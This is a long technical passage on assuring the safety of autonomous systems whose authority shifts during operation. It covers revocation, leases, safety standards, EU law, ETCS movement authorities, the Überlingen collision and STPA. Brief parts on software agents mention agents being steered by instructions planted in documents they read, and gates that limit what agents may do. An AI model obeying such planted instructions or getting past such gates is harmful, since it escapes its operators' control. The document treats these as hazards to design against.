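# Assuring the safety of autonomous systems whose authority and permissions change during operation

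## What changes when authority is not fixed in advance

Safety assurance means showing, through argument and evidence, that a machine or program is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its established methods come from systems in which the designer decides who controls what before the machine runs. The driver steers, for example, and the guard switch cuts the motor. In some autonomous systems, control shifts between parties during operation. A baler takes over the speed of the tractor that pulls it, a car hands control back to its driver, or a software agent passes part of its access to another agent. Anyone assuring the safety of such a system must also show that the right party holds control at each moment and loses it when it should.

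A hypothetical warehouse robot may enter an aisle only while no person is there. This rule is close to a real one. *Safe narrow pathways in rack warehouses* (2015), from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), covers aisles where a truck has less than half a metre of clearance on both sides. German rules allow trucks to work there only if a structural or technical measure keeps pedestrians out at the same time. The trucks move at up to 10 km/h while their drivers concentrate on the load. One recognised measure is a set of light beams at the entrance, with a recognition system that tells trucks from pedestrians and raises an alarm when the two are about to share the aisle. The system does not brake the truck, so the protection still depends on people heeding the alarm. The hypothetical robot has no driver, and a controller grants and withdraws its right to enter.

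*Authority* is a right, which the system recognises, to command a function or take a class of actions, such as the robot's right to drive in aisles. A *permission* is one specific item of authority, such as leave to enter aisle 7. *Capability* is what the robot is able to do, whether or not it has the authority; it can drive into an occupied aisle as easily as an empty one. *Delegation* is one agent giving another some of its own authority, usually for a task or a limited time. For example, the robot might let a smaller picking robot use aisle 7 in its place for two minutes. The *authority allocation* is who holds which authority at a given moment.

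When a worker steps through the light beam, the controller has to withdraw the robot's permission before it would have ended by itself. This is called *revocation*. The controller could instead issue a *lease*, which is authority that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. A lost radio message then shortens the robot's stay in the aisle and cannot prolong it. A *handover* transfers control from one holder to another, including between a person and a machine. The *authority ceiling* is the most authority an agent may ever receive. Whoever is accountable for the site fixes it in advance, for example by ruling that no robot may ever exceed walking pace in an aisle. *Effective authority* is the authority the robot holds now, and it never rises above the ceiling.

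A robot whose authority is revoked in the middle of an aisle still needs a *safe state*, a condition in which the system does no unacceptable harm if nobody acts further. Standing still with the brakes on probably qualifies, unless the robot is blocking the worker's only way out or holding a pallet four metres up. Handing control back to an operator likewise depends on the situation. According to *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, it is the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others, and the choice has to come from the safety analysis of the whole system. The entry does not yet give practical guidance, and that section is marked "To be determined".

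### Functional safety in brief

The vocabulary of risk is older and more settled. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values, so "safe" never means free of risk. The moving robot is a hazard, and a worker in the aisle beside it is in a hazardous situation. The aisle permission controls only exposure to the hazard, not the hazard itself, so a wrongly granted permission can remove the protection at once.

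*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission's introduction, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), contrasts a sensor that cuts power to a motor before it overheats, which is functional safety, with insulation that withstands the heat, which is not. Its example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis might find that lifting the cover by more than 5 mm must trigger the brake, and that the blade must stop within one second. These requirements describe a *safety function*, which achieves or maintains a safe state when a given hazard arises. A separate risk assessment then determines how reliably the function must work, given how bad the injury could be and how often somebody lifts the cover.

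Engineers express that confidence as a *safety integrity level*, or SIL, from 1 to 4. According to a later overview, IEC (2022), a SIL 1 function cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level cuts it ten times more, up to 100,000 at SIL 4. If a machine would otherwise kill someone about once in ten years, a SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 makes that about once in 800 years. The level applies to the whole safety function, including everything it needs to work. In the warehouse, that includes the light beams, the radio link and the brakes. It also includes the software that grants and revokes the permission, because that software keeps the robot and the worker apart.

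Failures are either *random* or *systematic*. Random failures come from hardware wearing out, and engineers can estimate their rates. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, software, maintenance or modification, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents by HSE, Britain's safety regulator, in which the specification was the primary cause of 44% and changes after commissioning were the primary cause of another 20%. The sample is small and comes from chemical and petroleum plant and machinery, but it fits the problem of shifting authority fairly well, because an allocation of authority that nobody considered is a gap in the specification, which spare sensors can't fix. The IEC introduction lists this omission among the causes of dangerous failure, describing it as leaving out a safety function that some mode of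 operation needs.

### Assurance cases and runtime monitors

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the argument as a hierarchy in which lower claims rest on concrete evidence and support the claims above them, and lists safety cases as one type of assurance case, alongside security and reliability cases. For the aisle, the top claim might be that no robot moves where a person is walking. The supporting claims would be that the beams detect every entry, that revocation reaches the robot within a stated time, and that the robot then stops within a stated distance. The case would also state assumptions, such as that every entrance to the aisle has a beam.

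Such an argument holds for one setting. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that the same humanoid robot has different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the argument can be kept valid as a system changes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and insist that it is a living document, which developers maintain from the start of development to decommissioning. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) holds that traditional cases suit only the time before deployment and can become wrong or obsolete in operation. The two positions address different speeds of change. A team can revise its argument when the warehouse installs a new door, but it cannot meet to do so each time the robot gains or loses permission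 to enter an aisle.

A *runtime monitor*, a component that checks stated conditions while the system operates, works at that faster speed. Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that model checking explores a complete model of the system in advance, while runtime verification analyses only the executions that occur and so suits systems that an analyst can observe only partly. The aisle monitor would watch a stream of events (person in, person out, robot in, robot out) and raise an alarm if the controller grants entry before the last person has left. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that engineers cannot directly monitor every property they can verify. For example, no finite period of observation can disprove "the robot eventually leaves the aisle", but a monitor can check "the robot leaves within 60 seconds".

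### Counting the allocations

If the robot has *k* independent permissions, each either on or off, there are 2^*k* possible allocations. Ten permissions give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. A function can also have more than two possible states. If any one of three machines may control each of ten functions, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible allocations.

The changes between allocations also need assurance. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) uses the term "authority transition" for a permitted change in what an agent may do once certain evidence is available. Ten permissions that can each be granted or withheld give 1,024 possible allocations. If permissions change one at a time, each allocation can change in ten ways, which makes 10,240 transitions. If any number can change at once, there are 1,024 × 1,023, or 1,047,552. Some transitions also pass through unintended allocations. Moving aisle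 7 from robot A to robot B appears to be a single step, but over a network the two messages arrive at different times, and for a moment either both robots hold the aisle or neither does.

These counts are a worst case. Where permissions do not interact, ten separate analyses are enough, and a designer can forbid most combinations. But someone still has to show that the permissions do not interact, and ordinary permissions easily do. Fraunhofer's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* describes automated vehicles that share space with people and whose top speed depends on the hazards of the zone. Permission to drive fast is harmless if the vehicle stays in an empty zone, and permission to enter a zone shared with people is harmless if it moves very slowly. A vehicle with both permissions could drive fast among people, a hazard that analysing each permission separately would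 not reveal.

According to the IEC introduction, safety can be determined only for a whole system in its environment, and for this purpose each allocation of authority is a slightly different system. This strains the methods described above, which assess a single system. Assurance at runtime offers some relief. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) observes that checking a system while it runs reduces the number of states to consider. The controller needs to judge only the current allocation and the one it is about to enter, but it must do so before the transition occurs.

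### When the agent stays the same and its authority lapses

The problems so far have come from changes in who holds which authority. Authority can also become unjustified when neither its allocation nor the agent has changed. The robot is the same after the worker steps into the aisle as it was before. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives a software example, in which a trading agent's owners tested it and let it trade on its own under stated assumptions about market volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe disruption then breaks those assumptions. The agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials are unchanged, but the case for letting it trade on its own no longer holds.

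Shajari therefore separates capability from justified authority. An agent can be able to act, and hold legitimate access, when current evidence and conditions no longer support letting it use that access. This distinction depends on another, between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. If someone spills oil in aisle 7, an earlier braking test on dry concrete is still valid, but it no longer applies to the floor the robot is driving on. The paper proposes assurance-conditioned authorization, which ties an agent's effective authority to the evidence that still applies.

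*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that evidence of an agent's competence shows that it will probably use authority effectively, but not that it will resist instructions an attacker has planted in its inputs or that a new tool stays within the limits of the old one. Worse, the test results and success rates often come from the same session that would gain more authority because of them.

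*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) states the danger of old permissions as a theorem: if the relevant conditions change continuously, a system that does not recompute authority at the moment of execution will eventually act on authority that is no longer valid. But the proof assumes that the change will at some point overturn the original grounds for the authority, which still has to be shown for any particular system. For example, a robot in an aisle that stays locked all night can run on a permission from that evening without harm. An assurer therefore needs to know which facts each permission depends on and how quickly those facts can change.

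### Three kinds of change

Changes of authority during operation fall into three kinds: switching among allocations that were analysed beforehand, combining machines that were never analysed together, and open-ended delegation by software agents. Assurance gets harder in that order because analysts can list fewer of the possible cases before the system runs. The kinds that are harder to assure are not necessarily more dangerous. A software agent allowed to edit a single text file may do far less harm than a car that returns control to its driver two seconds too late.

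Cars with "level 3" automation are a case of planned switching. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes this level as one in which the driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the car signals. Either the car or the person drives, and engineers can study both allocations for as long as they like. The transition between them is the difficult part. Critics doubt that the car's sensors can detect trouble far enough ahead for a distracted driver to regain awareness of the situation. The safety argument can therefore fail on timing even when there are only one permission and two allocations.

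Safety is also harder to assure when the machines come from different makers. Schneider and colleagues describe a round baler that controls the speed and steering of whatever tractor is pulling it. Industry guidelines define the interface, so the baler's maker knows how to send a speed command, but not how safely the tractor will carry it out or how far to trust a third-party sensor that helps to steer. Analysing each machine alone is not enough, because safe systems can be unsafe in combination, and unwanted acceleration during baling could start in the baler, the tractor or the sensor. Somebody has to take responsibility for the combination while it lasts, and the machines have to exchange safety guarantees, which is the purpose of conditional safety certificates. The baler's maker can still list in advance the hazards of baling and the guarantees it needs from any tractor.

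With software agents, that list is no longer fixed. An agent may receive a goal in place of a procedure, break it into tasks, pick its tools and pass permissions to other agents that did not exist when the work began, so the *k* in 2^*k* changes during the run. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that organisations' success in delegating to people does not show that they can safely delegate to agents. A colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and sanctioned, works at a pace that review procedures can match, and will often admit to being unsure. When an agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility. Agents also produce more than reviewers can check, and their fluent tone is a poor guide to their reliability. Outsiders can steer an agent through any document it reads. The system under assessment may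 also supply part of the analysis, whereas the older methods rely on people examining an artefact that takes no part in the examination.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* reduces the assurer's problem to three questions about any grant of authority. Has the agent or its task changed in a way that matters to the grant? If the grant still stands, how much authority should be active now? What is the limit that no evidence from the running system may raise? The first two questions must be answered repeatedly while the agent runs. The limit, called the authority ceiling, can be specified before the agent starts.

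## Check what the safety standards require and what they take as fixed

Somebody has to settle the authority ceiling before an autonomous system starts work. Safety standards add other things to settle beforehand, such as where the system ends, which hazards it presents and how reliably each protective function has to work. The standards don't forbid authority to change during operation, and European railways already run trains on authority that changes from minute to minute.

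Six standards matter most for the machines discussed so far. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety. ISO 26262 adapts it to faults in the electronics of road vehicles, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. UL 4600 applies to products that operate without human supervision.

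| Standard | Edition in December 2026 | What the team settles before operation |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second (2010); third in development | Scope of the equipment (Part 1, clause 7.3), hazards (7.4), allocation of safety functions (7.6) |
| ISO 26262 | Second (2018); third in preparation | Item definition (Part 3, clause 5), hazards and their ratings (clause 6) |
| ISO 21448 | First (2022) | Specification and design (clause 5), hazards (clause 6), triggering conditions (clause 7) |
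| ISO 13849-1 | Fourth (2023) | Specification of each safety function (clause 5) |
| ISO 10218 | Part 1: third (2025); Part 2: second (2025) | Robot modes and safety functions (Part 1), layout and tasks of the robot cell (Part 2) |
| UL 4600 | Third (2023) | Safety case (clause 5) and the indicators that will test it in use (clause 16) |

### The general standard and its revision

IEC 61508 uses the term *equipment under control* for the machine that might hurt someone. The team must draw a boundary around this equipment and its ordinary control system before analysing hazards. The analysis must cover every mode of operation and all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including misuse. The standard can therefore accommodate several authority allocations if the team analyses them, but it is less suited to a machine that acquires new parts. If the warehouse robot can pass its aisle permission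 to a picking robot, both robots belong inside the boundary from the start.

Clause 7.16 of Part 1 governs changes to the system. An authorised person has to request the change, and an impact analysis has to identify the hazards it could affect. If the change affects functional safety, the team has to return to the appropriate phase of development and repeat every phase after it. When a controller changes a robot's permissions because a worker has entered or left the aisle, it is carrying out a function that the team has already specified and validated, so the clause does not require a new request.

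Part 3, on software, comes closest to a ban. Its table of architectural techniques marks "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended for SIL 2 and above, though a project may still use the technique if it records its reasons and the assessor agrees. The term refers specifically to a program rearranging itself after a hardware fault to run on whatever equipment still works. Revoking an aisle permission is very different from this, but a software agent that loads new tools and starts new agents in the middle of a task is much closer, and its developers should expect an assessor to object.

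IEC (2010) published the software part of the second edition of IEC 61508 on 30 April 2010, and that edition is still the one used for certification. The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates experts to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third edition on its *Standards Development* page. Voting on Part 1 of that edition closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), the new Part 1 clarifies how artificial intelligence, human factors and security fall within its scope, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance. It also has more detailed rules on staff competence and the independence of those who check their work. In the software part, IEC adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and an annex on data-driven systems. None of the changes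 listed for Part 1 concerns who may command what, so waiting for the new edition will not settle a question about authority.

More specific rules on AI are being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report and sets no requirements. It describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to help design safety functions. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same uses in three parts. Part 1 is titled "Requirements", Part 2 offers guidance according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 contains examples. The series is not yet a safe basis for certification, because Part 3 was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The most promising of these arrangements for changing authority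 is the conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment. The AI can drive the warehouse robot in any way, but an ordinary, fully specified controller decides whether the robot may enter the aisle.

### Road vehicles

Under ISO 26262, the team first writes an *item definition*, which describes the function, its operating modes, its boundary and its assumptions about other systems in the car. The team then rates each hazard by the severity of the possible injury, by exposure (how often the situation occurs) and by *controllability*, the chance that the people involved can avoid the harm. Controllability depends on who holds authority. If the steering assistance fails, an attentive driver can probably hold the lane, but a driver who is reading a newspaper, as the system permits, may not. The same fault can therefore need a higher integrity level when the car is driving itself, so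 it would be a mistake to rate it only for the allocation of authority that seems normal.

The standard also permits suppliers to develop a part before they know which car it will go into. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker has to check those assumptions when it integrates the part. This is close to what a baler and a tractor need, but the carmaker checks before the car goes on sale, whereas the baler may be connected to its tractor for the first time in a field.

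ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them, and aims to shrink the set of unknown hazardous ones. That set includes allocations of authority that nobody considered. Clause 13 requires the manufacturer to keep watching for previously unknown hazards after release.

UL 4600 goes furthest in this direction. It requires a safety case, which independent assessors examine, but doesn't prescribe a particular design. The developer has to attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims in the case. These are measurements with thresholds, and a breach means that a claim may be false. For the warehouse, one indicator could count how often a robot is still moving two seconds after revocation. If the safety case claims that this never happens, a single event is enough reason to re-examine the argument. This approach doesn't require authority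 to stay fixed. But the feedback is slow, so developers can use it to correct a bad rule after weeks of data, not to stop a robot from entering an aisle when it shouldn't.

### Machines and robots

Machinery standards had rules for transferring authority before the current interest in autonomy. ISO 13849 requires a specification for every safety function, including its *performance level*, a reliability grade from a to e. It also has rules for when a technician takes local control of a machine with a portable panel. The switch that selects local control must be outside the danger zone, and changing between local and main control must not create a hazard. ISO 10218 adds *single point of control*, which means that while a technician is guiding a robot from a hand-held pendant, no other source may start the robot or take control from the pendant.

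ISO 10218 also allows a permission to vary continuously. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot must keep a protective distance from any person, so its permitted speed falls as someone approaches. Engineers decide in advance how to calculate this distance from the robot's stopping time, the person's walking speed and sensor uncertainty, and only the inputs change during operation.

The people who check such functions need some independence from those who wrote them. The companion standard IEC 62061 contains requirements on independence for software verification and for validation (edition 2.2, published in March; IEC, 2026). This independence matters when an AI tool produces both the control software and its tests.

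### When the law requires a fresh assessment

European law has its own threshold, the *substantial modification*, defined in the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. A change to a machine already on the market is substantial if (1) the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it, (2) it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and (3) it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Software updates can qualify, as can new parts. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the conformity assessment.

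Granting aisle 7 to a robot at noon is not a modification, because the manufacturer planned for it. Raising the speed limit above walking pace may legally make the site operator the manufacturer if the original manufacturer had not provided for the change and the site now needs a longer light curtain wired into the safety controller. An unplanned change of authority that raises the risk but requires no new guard falls outside the legal definition, though any competent engineer would still repeat the hazard analysis.

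The regulation also contains something very like an authority ceiling. Point 1.2.1 of its Annex III requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to establish the limits of the safety functions. It also bars both operators and the machine itself from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The machine may vary its behaviour within those limits.

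The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines the term differently. A change to an AI system after release is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count, even in a system that keeps learning. The reference to purpose matters for software agents because added authority could amount to a new purpose even if the model stays the same. For instance, an employer might give an agent permission to reject candidates after the provider had it assessed for sorting job applications.

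The Act originally applied its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws. The "digital omnibus" that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would apply them by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. A project plan should take its dates from the current consolidated text.

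### One movement authority, from issue to shortening

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the clearest evidence that safety rules don't need fixed authority. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Movement authority* entry defines the term as a train's permission to travel as far as a stated location, subject to the limits of the infrastructure. The agency has a separate entry for that location, *End of movement authority*. On a level 2 line, a trackside computer called the *radio block centre* sends these authorities to trains by radio. It works with the interlocking, the equipment that sets the points and locks a route for each train. The ERTMS Users Group's *Overall ETCS* (2024), a guideline from an organisation of railway infrastructure managers, explains how to engineer the process based on the official system requirements specification, SUBSET-026.

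When a train is travelling at 160 km/h towards the end of its authority, its on-board computer requests an extension some time before the train would have to brake. Engineers set this lead time to cover the radio messages in both directions, the setting of the route, and the processing at each end. They may add a margin because drivers tend to slow down early as they approach the end of their authority. Before it extends the authority, the radio block centre should check whether it has already given the same track to another train, in either direction, and whether that train has left. For a train under full supervision, it should also make sure that the track is clear. It cannot do this for a train running on sight, because the detection data might be missing.

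A train's request for an authority can be lost if the safe connection fails as the request is sent. The on-board computer still treats the message as sent, and the trackside cannot distinguish a lost request from one that the train never made. Repeating the request solves this, but a train may arrive with stored settings from another line that switch repetition off. If its request were then lost, the train would keep waiting for an authority, because the centre would have received no request to answer. The guideline therefore recommends that the centre send its own settings as soon as the connection opens.

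The authority can also expire, because each section of track within it may have a timer. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Section timer* entry, when the timer reaches the value set by the trackside, the section is no longer available and the authority shrinks accordingly. This is a lease in the sense used earlier. Another timer monitors the radio link. The agency's *T_NVCONTACT* entry defines it as the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts. The train then applies either the service brake or a *trip*, which is emergency braking that nobody can release until the train has stopped.

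The length of this timer affects safety. With a hypothetical setting of 20 seconds, a train at 160 km/h covers about 890 metres after the last message before it begins to brake. The ERTMS Users Group therefore asks engineers to allow for this delay in the interlocking's logic, for example when it cancels a route. A setting that is too short causes needless braking when reception is poor. Every message resets the timer, including routine ones, so if an order to shorten the authority is lost and a routine message then gets through, the train keeps its old authority and the timer starts again. The guideline recommends that the centre send no routine messages until the train has acknowledged the order.

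If something goes wrong ahead, the trackside can withdraw the train's authority in several ways. These differ mainly in what happens when the train is already too close to stop.

| Command | What the train does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operative shortening | Accepts the nearer end point only if it can still stop there | Changing the route of a train |
| Shortened authority | Takes the nearer end point regardless; may brake, and trips if it passes the point | Obstacle in a later part of the route |
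| Conditional emergency stop | Tries to stop at the stated place; if already past it, keeps its old authority | Checking that the right train entered a section |
| Unconditional emergency stop | Trips at once and stays put until the trackside cancels the order | Danger in the section the train occupies |
| Speed restriction of 0 km/h | Brakes but keeps its authority | People or animals on the line |

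With co-operative shortening, once the train has accepted the nearer end point, the trackside can release the rest of the route to another train without waiting for a timer, because the first train will not use it. The zero speed restriction allows the easiest recovery, since the train does not trip. However, the restriction has to cover a long enough stretch of track, because a train that slides past its end is free to accelerate again.

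Some dangers, such as a rockfall that a driver reports by phone, reach the system only through a person. *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by the Signaller* (2026), a draft procedure from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, covers such cases. The signaller checks whether a supervised train is heading for the danger and picks a stopping point anywhere between the front of the train and the end of its authority. The trackside then moves the end of authority to that point. Afterwards, the signaller looks for unsupervised trains and has to contact their drivers by voice. The draft also requires the system to offer as few revocation commands as possible, to prevent mistakes. This requirement is a fair criticism of the table above, whose five commands give engineers precision but are a lot to choose from during an emergency.

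### A fixed rule with varying content

The integrity requirements here are as strict as any in the field. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) sets a tolerable hazard rate of 10^-9 per hour for random failures of the on-board equipment, and the same rate for the trackside equipment. If 10,000 trains each ran for 5,000 hours a year, the on-board figure would allow one such failure across the fleet every 20 years. The hazard is exceeding the speed or distance limits that ETCS has received. The figure does not cover errors in those limits, so a signaller's mistake could still send a correctly supervised train into danger.

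Under the same regulation, a radio block centre may extend and shorten authorities throughout the day without anyone's approval. But a railway or supplier that changes the design or implementation of ETCS must follow a formal risk management process and have an accredited body assess the result independently. The rules for granting an authority, for ending it, and for what the train does when it receives no messages are therefore fixed, while each authority can vary in which train it covers, how far that train may go and until when.

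This also addresses much of the worry about counting allocations. Engineers show that the rule never gives the same track section to two trains in any combination it can produce, so they don't list every combination of trains and sections. The guideline allows exceptions. The check for a second train may fail where trains join or split in a station. When the interlocking fails, the signaller takes full responsibility for letting trains proceed, and auxiliary signals bypass some of the usual checks. The certified rule then no longer fully applies, so the operating procedures need their own assurance.

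Planned switching fits this pattern well because the allocations are known and a team can treat the conditions for moving between them as a safety function under IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. A team needs evidence to determine whether a particular driver can take over in time, and the standards do not prevent it from seeking that evidence.

Current safety standards can accommodate a combination of machines from different makers only if the makers follow shared rules. In ETCS, one company may build the train's equipment and another the trackside equipment. The combination works because the European Commission standardises how every train reacts to trackside data and forbids either side from imposing extra requirements on the other. Tractors and balers share a command interface, and ISO 25119 grades the risks of their control functions, but their makers lack safety guarantees about each other's machines.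 The standards can accommodate this combination once someone has specified and assessed those guarantees.

The existing standards mostly don't cover open-ended delegation among software agents. A railway movement authority always specifies a stretch of track and the speeds allowed on it, so its consequences are predictable, but an agent with permission to edit a file could correct a typing error or change the settings of a brake controller. An assurer can apply the standards only to the part of such a system that follows a fixed rule, such as a gate that blocks every agent from writing to the brake controller. Whatever the agents do with the rest of their authority must be harmless, or some other protection must deal with it.

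### The case for new standards

Schneider and colleagues think this is not enough. They argue that current standards give insufficient guidance on cooperative automated systems because the standards were written with closed systems and little automation in mind. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, add that established methods would force developers to make such strict worst-case assumptions that they could not build autonomous systems at a reasonable price. For example, a warehouse robot that always has to assume a wet floor and a person behind every rack would hardly move. Weiss and Trapp want the system to assess its own safety as it runs and adjust its performance to the actual risk.

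Their complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the standards prohibit anything. A rule that permits higher speed on a dry floor is still a fixed rule, if the robot can measure dryness reliably. The harder proposals let the system estimate risk with a learned model. Schneider and colleagues would use such estimates to adjust parameters that developers normally fix, such as the safe distance between cars. ETCS offers little support for this, because its movement authorities depend on locked points and track detection, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

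Schneider and colleagues concede much of this. They call it an open question whether safety measures for AI-based models can ever be as effective as those for conventional software, and they keep a conventional last layer of defence that is responsible for safety, an arrangement related to the one in ASTM F3269 for aircraft. They are more confident about machines that exchange simple, pre-checked guarantees, which engineers can develop to high integrity with familiar methods. They say this approach is held back partly by the lack of common formats and protocols for sharing safety information between makers. A new standard could supply these without settling the question about AI-based models. Until one does, each machine has to make worst-case assumptions about the machines it works with, which reduces performance.

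## Find the hazards that changing authority creates

The standards require a team to analyse hazards in every mode of operation, but the most familiar methods work through a system part by part. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, an analyst lists how each part could fail and traces the consequences. In *fault tree analysis*, the analyst starts from an accident, such as a robot hitting a worker, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it, such as a dead light beam or a worn brake. Both methods suit hardware that wears out, but neither prompts an analyst to ask what happens when two working controllers command the same robot, or when neither does because each leaves it to the other. An analyst who thinks of conflicting commands unprompted can add them to a fault tree.

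Leveson's *STPA Handbook* (2018) points out that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. Changing authority creates more of these interactions, because every handover involves at least two controllers and a moment when they may disagree.

### Two sound commands over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The aircraft had been cruising at about 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and one air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if necessary, commands a climb or a descent. The two units coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

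*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, radio recordings and TCAS data.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins to order a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
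| 21:34:58 | | Pilot starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports the descent by radio; the controller misses it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb; the descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out twice that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. TCAS can reverse its commands only under strict conditions, including that the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This encounter did not meet all of those conditions.

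The BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft and no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. The controller's order came too late to keep the prescribed distance between the aircraft, but it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. In Zurich, maintenance work had shut down the main telephone system, the backup had a fault, and the radar was running in a mode without the visual conflict alert, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A part-by-part analysis could have found those weaknesses, but probably not the conflict between the controller's order and the TCAS command.

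A TCAS command is meant to override the controller's authority over climb and descent until the danger has passed, but the rules in force did not make this clear. International guidance left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manuals treated the controller as the main protection against collisions, yet also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. The controller had no automatic way of knowing that TCAS had intervened. The BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, which would settle who holds authority. It also recommended developing a data link that reports TCAS commands to the ground, so that controllers would know when authority had shifted.

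### STPA in four steps

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. Component failure is only one way control can fail.

A team first defines the losses it wants to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the boundary of the system. For the aircraft, the loss is death and the hazard is two aircraft too close together. The team then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Each controller has a *process model*, its representation of the state of what it controls. In a diagram of Überlingen, arrows run from both the Zurich controller and TCAS to each crew, but none runs from TCAS back to the Zurich controller.

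In the third step, the team asks when it would be hazardous to give each command, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Each such case is an *unsafe control action*, which the team writes as a sentence naming the controller, the command and the context, such as "the Zurich controller orders a descent too late, when the aircraft are already within seven nautical miles of each other."

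The fourth step is to find scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of an operator who approves a plan for a fleet of drones after the plan has stopped serving the mission. One explanation is that the fleet's software revises its proposals so often that the operator is always reviewing them. This can happen without anything failing, and it gives the designer a reason to limit how often the software may revise a plan.

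STPA would probably have drawn attention to the missing arrow at Überlingen. Its third step is weaker because it examines one controller's command at a time, and the commands that sent the Tupolev and the Boeing down were each sound on their own. A careful analyst can mention the other command in the context, but the basic method does not check pairs of commands systematically.

Several MIT theses have tried to close this gap. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) found conflicts among three driver-assistance systems that would have kept them from working together on the road. Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) introduced STPA-Coordination, which adds four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements to check, including authority and communication. The extension most relevant to changing authority is STPA-Teaming,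 from Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024).

### Nine interactions between controllers

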